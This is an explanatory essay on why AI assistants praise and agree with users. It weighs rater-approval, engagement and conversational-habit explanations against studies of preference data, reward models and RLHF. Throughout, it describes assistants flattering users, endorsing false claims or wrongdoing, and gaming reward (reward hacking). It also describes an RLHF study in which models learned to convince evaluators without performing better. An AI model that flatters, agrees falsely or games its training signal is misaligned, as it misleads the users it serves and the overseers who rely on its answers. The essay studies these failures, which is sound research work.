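# Why AI assistants praise and agree with users: raters' approval, engagement or conversational habit

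## What assistants say, how they are trained, and what needs explaining

Sycophancy in an AI assistant means agreeing with users, siding with them or praising them more than the facts or merits warrant. In a very small example from a bug report about Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, a user typed "Yes please." and the assistant answered "You're absolutely right!" An online summary of the report, *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything*, points out that the user had said nothing that could be right or wrong.

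Most regular users of chat assistants have been told "Great question" or something similar. Assistants also take the user's side more often than other people do. People variously attribute this behaviour to how companies train assistants, how those companies earn money, and the ordinary conventions of conversation. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people use one word for several behaviours and ask different questions when they ask why assistants behave this way.

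### Three behaviours under one name

Stock praise is a fixed approving phrase used with little regard for merit. "You're absolutely right!" is worded as agreement, but it works as stock praise when there is no claim to agree with, as in the bug report.

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. "Great job" is warranted for a five-year-old who gets a simple sum right, but not for an engineer. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimate how good the user's contribution is, subtract how good one would expect it to be from that person, and use the difference to determine how much praise is warranted. They count only praise above that amount as excessive. By this measure, 12.0% of answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 overpraised the user, compared with 29.0% for Qwen3 30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash,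 two Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate varied widely by subject and was 41.9% on moral reasoning but 0.3% on chemistry.

That spread counts against the view that praise is purely a reflex, since a reflex should appear in chemistry too. But the measure includes tailored compliments as well as stock ones, so it is weak evidence about fixed openers in particular. What counts as "excessive" is also partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels (a kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

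Agreement with false claims is a different behaviour. Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks for the answer, and the assistant replies 5. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, count this reply as sycophantic only if the same model gives the right answer when nobody has suggested a wrong one. This condition excludes errors the model would have made without the user's suggestion.

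An assistant can endorse a user's conduct without making a factual claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. The human figure is zero only because the researchers selected the posts this way. An assistant can even endorse users while contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it has rejected the literal claim and taken the user's side.

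So an assistant can praise without agreeing, and endorse without doing either. Praise and agreement are also largely separate inside the models. In 2025 experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They averaged the activations over answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average over answers that did not, and treated the difference as the direction for that behaviour. The direction for praise was almost at right angles to the direction for agreement at every depth of the network (a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When the researchers added the praise direction to the activations as the model was answering, praise increased and agreement hardly changed. Adding the direction for false agreement increased false agreement, with little effect on praise.

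The materials were artificial, consisting of sums and simple facts with compliments that the researchers had inserted. Separate mechanisms also don't prove separate origins, because one training signal could have taught both behaviours. Still, the result means we can't assume that a cause found for one behaviour also holds for the other. The researchers did not test the endorsement of conduct.

The research literature makes that assumption easy to make. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims and 12 with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Of two standard tests, SycEval, which checks whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's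 framing when people ask for advice, ranks Gemini as the least. An earlier review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), counted five main ways of measuring sycophancy, from asking "Are you sure?" to telling the model who the user is, and warned that they are based on different concepts.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts define sycophancy differently. When they rated 24 specific behaviours as more or less sycophantic, any two of them tended to disagree a good deal (the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would be perfect).

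Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who insincerely flatters the powerful for gain, as Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) found in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. But behaviour alone does not reveal a motive, and most current research leaves motive out. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test that doesn't depend on it. The user must express a belief, preference or view of themselves; the answer must move towards it; and the answer must, as a result, lose accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed. Politeness and warranted agreement don't meet the last condition. The most famous phrase in the dispute may not count as sycophancy on this definition either, because the "Yes please" exchange probably doesn't meet that condition. An honest adviser would have gone on to do the same work without the compliment.

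### From text prediction to a deployed assistant

An assistant begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Because that writing contains compliments and expressions of agreement, a base model can already produce both.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labs have since added to this method, but disputes about praise still use the paper's terms. OpenAI started with the base model GPT-3 and paid workers to write example answers, which the model learned to imitate. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. If the examples open with a friendly phrase, the model learns to copy it before anyone has judged which answers are better.

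Then raters, the people paid to judge answers for training, saw several answers to the same prompt and ranked them. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, each recording which of two answers a person preferred. Records of this kind are preference data. From them OpenAI trained a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score meant to predict how much people will like it. Training fits the scores so that the gap between two of them equals the log odds that a rater would choose one answer over the other:

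P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose the version with a compliment 55 times out of 100, everything else being equal. The compliment then adds about 0.2 points, a small bonus but one available in every conversation.

In the last step of the 2022 recipe, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the model towards high-scoring answers. No rater needs to read these new answers, because the reward model takes the raters' place. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. How much a slight bias in the preference data grows during training depends partly on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores.

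After an assistant is released, its users can supply ratings too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o too flattering. *„No přesně!“ Proč AI nadšeně souhlasí*, a Czech article from Centrum.cz, reports that one of the changes behind the update was an extra training signal based on users' ratings of answers, which together with other changes pushed the model towards short-term satisfaction. A paid rater compares answers to someone else's question, perhaps under written instructions, while a user is often reacting to a verdict on their own idea.

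Reward hacking, which Anthropic calls "specification gaming", means gaining a high training score in a way that the score's designers did not want. It can happen with any training score, including those that have nothing to do with praise. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game in which checkpoints along the course gave points. The highest score came from circling the checkpoints for ever and never finishing the race. An AI needs no cunning to learn this, because trial and error will lead it to keep circling if that earns the most points.

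Anthropic lists flattery as another example of the same failure, but the comparison holds only in part. The boat's designers wanted it to finish the race, and circling clearly didn't do that. With praise, the raters may really have liked the responses they chose. If so, the reward model predicted their preferences correctly, and the mistake was treating what they liked as the goal. Alternatively, the reward model may have overestimated how much they liked the praise. Either case would count as reward hacking if the developers didn't want the result, but a better reward model would help only in the second case.

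### What each explanation explains

According to the raters' approval explanation, the people who compared answers tended to prefer those that agreed with the user or flattered them, and the reward model learned this preference. RLHF then trained assistants to produce more of the kinds of answers that the reward model scored highly.

According to the commercial explanation, companies tune and select models for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, and people return to an assistant that makes them feel clever. The phrases could then have become common even if raters didn't like them, as long as the versions that used them kept people coming back.

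On the conversational account, "You're absolutely right!" is a convention, much like the "right, so" people say to acknowledge a remark before acting on it. Because a model generates each word based on the words before it, the opener also makes the answer more likely to accept a correction and build on it.

Another argument is that the phrases work badly, since they mostly seem to irritate people, including Claude Code's users. Training that had optimized for persuasion would presumably have produced subtler phrases, so these crude ones look more like a by-product.

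These explanations address three different questions: what in training selected the behaviour (cause), what the model is doing when it produces the phrase (process), and what the phrase does to the people who read it (effect). The raters' account and the commercial account are about cause. The conversational account is mainly about process, though it also suggests a cause, imitation of human talk. The argument from bad persuasion draws a conclusion about cause from a claim about effect.

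Process is the hardest of these to infer from a transcript. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Google's open model Gemma 2 to go along with people out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict, across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time, while a simple classifier given the model's activations made no errors from the fourteenth layer onwards. The instructions had created those differences. When the researchers removed the instructions and left only the pressure of the situations, accuracy was still 96.7%, although a classifier could then be detecting the kind of situation as much as the kind of agreement. Similar agreeable text can evidently come from different internal states, but these results don't establish which of them, if any, produces an unprompted "You're absolutely right!"

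Once these questions are separated, several explanations treated as rivals can be true together. Raters may have rewarded a convention that the base model had picked up from human conversation, and the convention may also steer the rest of the answer. The raters' and conversational accounts conflict only over whether preference training was needed. If models use the phrases just as often before any preference training, the ratings had little effect on how often they appear. The raters' account and the commercial account can also both be true, since they may describe different stages in making one product. They compete when someone names the main cause for a particular model. The order of events then matters, because engagement data cannot be the origin of a phrase that was common before the company used any.

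Seeking approval and repeating a habit conflict as descriptions of a single answer. A model seeking approval produces a phrase because something in its computation tracks what would please this user, while a model repeating a habit produces the phrase whoever is asking. The same model might still seek approval when giving moral advice and repeat a habit when writing code.

The argument from bad persuasion conflicts with the commercial account if that account holds that the stock phrases themselves bring people back. It hardly weakens the raters' account, because a rater may see a compliment only once, in a side-by-side comparison, and mildly prefer it, even though a programmer may see the same compliment forty times in an afternoon. Defenders of the commercial account can reply that participants in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing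 to use them again, but those models were endorsing what people had done in a quarrel. One of the experiments also varied the tone of the answers, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like, which made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The effects there came from the endorsement, and none of the experiments tested the effect of "Great question" by itself.

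## The case that praise is learned from raters' approval

According to the rater-approval explanation, an assistant can learn to flatter without anyone wanting it to. If raters favour agreeable answers slightly more than their quality warrants, the reward model learns that bias, and training amplifies it until the assistant agrees far more often than the raters' mild preference would suggest.

Any step in this explanation could fail. Raters may not prefer praise and agreement, the reward model may miss or exaggerate that preference, and training may mostly reinforce other qualities that raters like, such as accuracy. Most of the evidence is about agreement with false claims, and little of it is about compliments.

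### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when RLHF makes a model agree more with users who have said something false. They mostly assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given earlier that links scores to choices. They idealise training as maximising the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which in practice has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. A larger value of the parameter β (beta) reduces the weight of the penalty and so increases the optimisation pressure.

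This trade-off has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training only takes answers the model could already give and shifts probability from the low-scoring ones to the high-scoring ones.

The change in any behaviour follows from the same formula. For agreement it is:

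change in agreement rate = Cov(agreement, e^(β × score)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(β × score) than its other answers. When β is small, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. The rise is then roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the gap, where p is the share of answers that agreed before training.

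The gap comes from raters' choices in mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The reward model can't learn whether raters prefer agreement to correction from a comparison between two agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues measure this preference by averaging, over the mixed pairs, the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. They call the average the mixed-pair bias. If raters choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts and the reward model has unlimited data, the mean reward gap equals the mixed-pair bias.

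Suppose a user has said something false and the starting model agrees 40% of the time. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. For simplicity, assume all agreeing answers get the same score, and so do all correcting ones. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so the two scores differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. Those odds start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. At β = 1 they become 1, and the model agrees half the time. At β = 3 they become 2.25, and it agrees 69% of the time. The table also shows results for stronger pressure and two other starting points.

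| Agreement before training | Raters' choice of agreement in mixed pairs | Agreement at β = 1 | At β = 3 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 69% | 97% |
| 1% | 60% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 37% |
| 40% | 52.5% | 42% | 47% | 64% |

In the first row, raters choose the correction four times in ten, yet by β = 10 users almost never get it. The model in the second row hardly ever agrees with users at the start, so there are few agreeing answers to promote, and the same raters have little effect on it until β is high. The mathematics doesn't show where on this scale a real assistant falls.

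Training doesn't always increase agreement, even when raters usually prefer it. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can choose agreement in nearly every mixed pair while agreeing answers still get the lower average score, if a few of those answers lose very badly. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the mean reward gap is slightly negative (about −0.09), and very gentle training makes the model agree less. Stronger training makes it agree more. By β = 1, the fawning answers have almost disappeared, the other agreeing answers have become more common, and agreement has risen from 40% to 47%. If real preferences look like this, RLHF should remove crude flattery and leave more of the plausible kind. This fits assistants' quiet agreement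 with a user's mistake better than it fits open praise such as "You're absolutely right!"

### What raters prefer

The mathematics shows what would happen if raters leaned towards agreement, but data is needed to establish whether they do. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first detailed attempt to find out, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference data from Anthropic, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict from these comparisons which answer the rater had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore seem to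 capture much of what a reward model could learn from these raters.

Other things being equal, the strongest features changed the chance that raters chose an answer by about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Raters also favored truthful answers, so they gave some weight to facts. The estimate depends on GPT-4's labels. Sharma and colleagues combined the effects of matching users' stated and implied beliefs because the two overlapped too much to separate.

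*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for softer behaviour in preference data: validating the user's feelings or views, hedging instead of giving clear advice, and accepting the user's framing. It compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets. Validation appeared in 38% of the preferred answers and 33% of the rejected ones, and hedging in 58% and 54%. The differences were also small in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, at 5% against 4% for validation and 47% against 41% for hedging. One of the three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, records an AI judge's preferences rather than people's.

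Neither sample of preference data showed a significant difference for accepting the user's framing. When people ask for advice, models accept their framing 88% of the time, compared with 60% for human advisers. These data don't show that raters' preferences produce that gap.

The most serious challenge to the raters' account comes from a group at Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that earlier work often counted agreement without asking whether the user was right. They used an AI grader to judge both the user's claim and how far each answer went along with it, on a seven-step scale. They applied it to HH-RLHF; to Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.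 The preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of HH-RLHF comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

These margins often came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When a user's factual claim was correct, raters in HH-RLHF favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the "simple causal story" in which raters generally prefer agreement and models learn flattery from that preference.

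The small size of the preference is a weak objection to the raters' account, which holds that training amplifies a slight preference. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52.5% in Community Alignment. These figures are close to the percentages in the table above, though the match is loose because an answer can be one step more agreeable without endorsing anything false.

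The objection that raters mostly reward warranted agreement is harder to answer, but it isn't decisive. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so raters preferred unwarranted agreement in some datasets but not in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that if most users in a dataset are right, even good ratings could teach the reward model to favour agreement whether or not the user is right.

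The case is weaker for compliments. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question, they had a language model write one plain answer and one full of agreement and praise. One of their examples of flattery begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the flattering answer in about half the pairs.

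These people appeared indifferent, and if they were, training would have no preference to amplify. But with only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the test could easily miss a true preference of 55%. The flattery was also much heavier than a stock opener. Someone who dislikes a whole paragraph of it may still like an answer slightly more if it begins "Good question".

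### What reward models learn

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Their prompts involved factual questions. In some, the user added a wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and in others the user challenged the assistant's earlier answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three fairly small open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On about 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user's view had the higher average score.

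On the other 60–70% of questions, the correcting answers generally scored better, so training on these scores should make a model more truthful there. This partly supports the raters' account, since agreement is rewarded on some questions and correction on others. Even where agreement scored better, on 30–40% of questions, the result may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user can also make an answer warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or tone.

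A reward model might also favour a user's wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ruled this out by keeping only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, five reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The 63% came from an older model, but a newer one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%.

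Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to agreement and subtracting it. This method reduced other biases, such as reward models' penalty for answers that expressed uncertainty, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This result would be expected if reward models had learned from data in which agreement was usually deserved, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect. Neither group compared the reward models' scores with the choices of the raters who supplied the training data, so the bias could also have arisen when the models generalised from those choices.

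Human raters are no longer the only source of preference data. Sharma and colleagues report that, already in 2023, the reward model for Claude 2 learned partly from an AI's judgements. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to rely more on written rules and AI oversight, which might avoid the biases of human raters. Other evidence suggests that AI judges can favour sycophancy too. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people did. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that Gemma, a Google model, made under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model still gave it a positive weight.

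An AI judge may have learned its preference for flattery from earlier human ratings, in which case raters' approval still explains the praise, though indirectly. The preference may also have come from somewhere else. In either case, a developer who replaces raters with AI judges may still be rewarding flattery.

### Whether assistants follow the scores

A biased score matters only if it changes what the assistant says. Best-of-N sampling can test this without further training. It draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means more optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues divided their prompts into those where answers agreeing with the user had scored higher on average and those where answers correcting the user had. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, as their theory predicts.

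This test is a little circular, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the researchers sorted the prompts using one model's answers and ran best-of-N on another's, so the bias was not limited to one model's answers. They also found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than before, though they compared only one such pair.

Sharma and colleagues had less consistent results with Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N reduced some kinds of sycophancy, and during Claude 2's own training some kinds rose while another hardly changed. They then added a request for truthful answers, whatever the user believed, to the start of the text that the reward model scored. With this addition, the same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers. So even where optimising for the ordinary scores reduced sycophancy overall, it left some that the reward model could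 detect.

Researchers can also change the score and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from AI judges. Some judges used written criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and others used criteria that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first set of criteria had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the second. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

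*From Constitutions to Control* reports the opposite experiment, in which the reward penalised sycophancy. After training, the feedback that all three models gave on a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text that the training had left out. Together these experiments show that the reward affects how sycophantic assistants are. They don't show where the sycophancy of existing assistants came from, since a penalty could suppress a habit learned from ordinary text.

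Preference training may increase sycophancy even when nobody has rewarded it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that after preference training on neutral data, models became more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged, depending on which teacher model generated the data. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had first answered correctly, followed by objections such as "That's wrong!" If this also happens in commercial training, a rise in sycophancy after preference training does not by itself show that raters preferred sycophantic answers.

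A more worrying way to win approval is to mislead the rater. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF had made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them better at the tasks tested, which were answering questions about long stories and writing programs. Critics who examined the code found that the model had little chance to succeed honestly in the story experiment, because the researchers had cut the stories so short that it could not have worked out the answer in roughly 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

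The critics repeated one version of the experiment with full stories, a newer model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the misleading behaviour did not appear. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, and the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate human judges who lack the time to check a long document, and that they had never rewarded deception.

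Judges like that exist, but a result that disappears with a newer model and different prompts is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where they had found similar but milder cuts. They also accept that training on human approval generally creates an incentive to mislead.

### Whether this is reward hacking

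People who accept that models learn to praise and agree from raters' approval still disagree about whether to call this reward hacking. Fein and colleagues use the term when a model is trained on an imperfect substitute for what its developers want and ends up worse at the real thing. They list agreement with users as one possible outcome. On this reading, the developers wanted accurate and useful answers and used raters' approval as a substitute. Agreeing with a mistaken user raises approval without improving the answer.

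Shapira and colleagues take the opposite view. They contrast RLHF with tasks in which a program can check the answer, such as a mathematical proof. A proof checker that rewards a false proof is faulty. A reward model, however, is meant to predict what raters will prefer, so if they prefer agreement, a high score for agreement is a correct prediction. Shapira and colleagues therefore call sycophancy "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of the reward model. The developers needed to measure which answer was better but measured what raters liked instead.

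Both readings fit the broad definition of reward hacking, and they differ mainly over the remedy. If raters really prefer agreement, more data of the same kind will only reinforce the reward model's high scores for agreement, so developers need to ask raters a different question or find another measure.

In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the flattering answers about as often as people did, but often didn't match people's judgments of which flattering answers were better. Optimisation favours whatever scores highest, which will include some answers that people would have rejected.

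Raters can also choose a sycophantic answer because they don't know it is wrong, which is a different cause from a taste for agreement or an error by the reward model. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers pairs of answers to a user who held a common misconception. One answer explained the truth, and the other, which the researchers had picked from 4,096 drafts, defended the misconception as persuasively as possible. The workers could not look anything up. On the hardest misconceptions, the average worker chose the false answer more than 35% of the time. The false answer agreed with the user rather than the workers, so it didn't flatter them and probably convinced them. Majority votes among several workers were more accurate than individual choices. This suggests that the workers were making mistakes, because a vote would not cancel out a taste they all shared.

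Claude 2's reward model scored the false answer higher in 45% of these hardest cases. When the truthful answer contradicted the user without explaining why, the false one scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The 95% figure probably reflects a preference for explanations as much as for agreement, since an unexplained contradiction isn't very helpful.

For developers who think raters really do like agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false claim. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. In the worked example it is 0.41 points, which exactly cancels the raters' preference, so the model would still agree with false claims 40% of the time, as it did before training. The proposal also needs a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false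 claim, and Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their version in training. Even if it worked, it would not reduce stock praise such as "Great question", which doesn't endorse a false claim.

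## The case that praise serves to keep people using the product

The commercial explanation is about which models a company decides to keep. If flattery brings people back, the company will keep a flattering model where it would have rejected a blunter one, even if nobody there asks for flattery. It could also find a reliable way to remove flattery and still decide not to use it.

Web designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that tricks people into doing things they would prefer not to do, such as keeping a subscription that is easy to start but takes a phone call to cancel. Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, argues that constant validation is a dark pattern because it leads people to spend more time talking to the model. He compares it to the short-video feeds of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, where the recommendation system kept showing whatever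 held people's attention, without anyone having to decide which clips were compulsive. Goedecke asks what will happen when companies tune a model's personality in the same way.

He also describes a loop that video feeds lack. A model's praise convinces someone that their blog post is groundbreaking, readers ignore the post, and the disappointed author goes back to the model for comfort.

Assistants resemble feeds less closely in how they learn. A feed shows a clip to one viewer and records within seconds whether they watched it. An assistant's compliment is followed by a whole answer, and whether the user comes back next week depends on that answer, their work and much else. It would therefore be hard to tell from return visits which sentences brought people back.

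A company can much more easily compare whole models, by giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and seeing which group returns more often. Suppose 60% of users return in a given week, and a more flattering version would raise that to 60.1%. By the usual formula for sample sizes, a test with just under four million people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. A company of that size could therefore act on an effect far too small for any academic experiment to find. Its staff might know that one version kept more users without knowing that flattery was the reason.

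### What a company would have to have done

The claim that companies use flattery to keep customers has at least three versions. In the most direct one, the company includes a measure of engagement, such as return visits or conversation length, in the training reward, which pushes the model towards answers that increase it. Proving this would require a description of the training signals from a company document, a court case or someone who worked on the model. The model's behaviour isn't enough, because a model trained on raters' approval might flatter in the same way.

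Goedecke's post shows how easily an outsider can be wrong about how a model is trained. He wrote that training rewards a model when users click thumbs-up. He later added a note saying that OpenAI had not used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for reinforcement learning before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Even if it had, a thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, not that they came back to the product.

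A company might instead leave engagement out of training but use it to choose which model to release, by trying several candidates on users and releasing the one people use most. This works like best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of answers and users in place of the reward model. Goedecke thinks something similar already happens with arena benchmarks, public contests in which people see answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they like more. These contests measure which answer people like in the moment, so they would support the claim about engagement only if the preferred models also kept more users. The best evidence would be a record showing that a company rejected a less flattering model because fewer people came back to it, even though it did equally well on other tests.

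The most modest version of this argument is that companies tolerate flattery that has other causes, such as raters' preferences or the imitation of human conversation, because removing it might drive users away. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, compares assistants with social media in KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, an NPR report. But he also says that developers don't necessarily set out to make assistants sycophantic, and that training a model to be helpful and harmless can accidentally make it a people-pleaser.

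A company could also cause false agreement unintentionally by making its assistant friendlier for commercial reasons. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares original models with versions trained to be warmer, on the same questions, with and without a wrong belief added by the user. This isolates the errors that appear only when the user has suggested them. As the title states, warmth training can make these errors more common.

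Showing that a company tolerated flattery for profit would require evidence that it knew about the problem, had a workable remedy and didn't use it for commercial reasons. Even then, the commercial motive would explain why the flattery lasted but not how it began, so raters' approval could still have been the original cause.

The closest thing to inside testimony in Goedecke's post is a quotation from Mikhail Parakhin, whom he describes as an AI insider, and it doesn't fit any of these versions neatly. Parakhin was discussing the introduction of memory, a feature that lets an assistant keep notes about its user. He said the developers first planned to let people see their profiles, but hid them after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he wrote. If this is accurate, developers deliberately trained for flattery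 to avoid offending customers. That is a commercial motive, but it doesn't require anyone to have measured engagement. The evidence is also a single social media post about one feature.

### Whether people prefer an assistant that takes their side

Supporters of every version of this argument assume that sycophancy makes people more willing to use an assistant, or at least that companies have reason to think so. As evidence, they most readily cite the experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026.

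Four of the 11 models were proprietary: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The other seven, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, had open weights, which anyone can download. Cheng and colleagues tested them between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them.

The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, appears to combine differences in percentage points. For 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers from Reddit or professional columnists endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models did so "48% more", and its chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. The 48 is therefore in percentage points, which means the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often as people did. Scientific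 American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user, which could be misread as a relative increase that would put the models at only about 58%.

The 87% is weaker evidence because it is based only on answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. The researchers excluded neutral answers and those that only implied approval. For the median model, this left 885 answers to the 3,027 requests.

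In the Reddit test, models sided with 51% of the posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. The researchers allowed only a verdict for or against the poster, so the test measured side-taking, not compliments. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins, and readers replied that visitors should take their rubbish home. When GPT-4o answered at length, it called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports. A third collection held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they took a clear side, but there were no human answers for comparison.

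The commercial explanation doesn't easily account for the open-weight models. People can run a small model such as Mistral 7B on their own computers, where its developer can't see whether they keep using it. Yet even the least sycophantic of the 11 models was far above the human rate. Usage data therefore doesn't seem necessary for a model to side with its users, although developers of open models may run their own chat services or train on text from commercial assistants.

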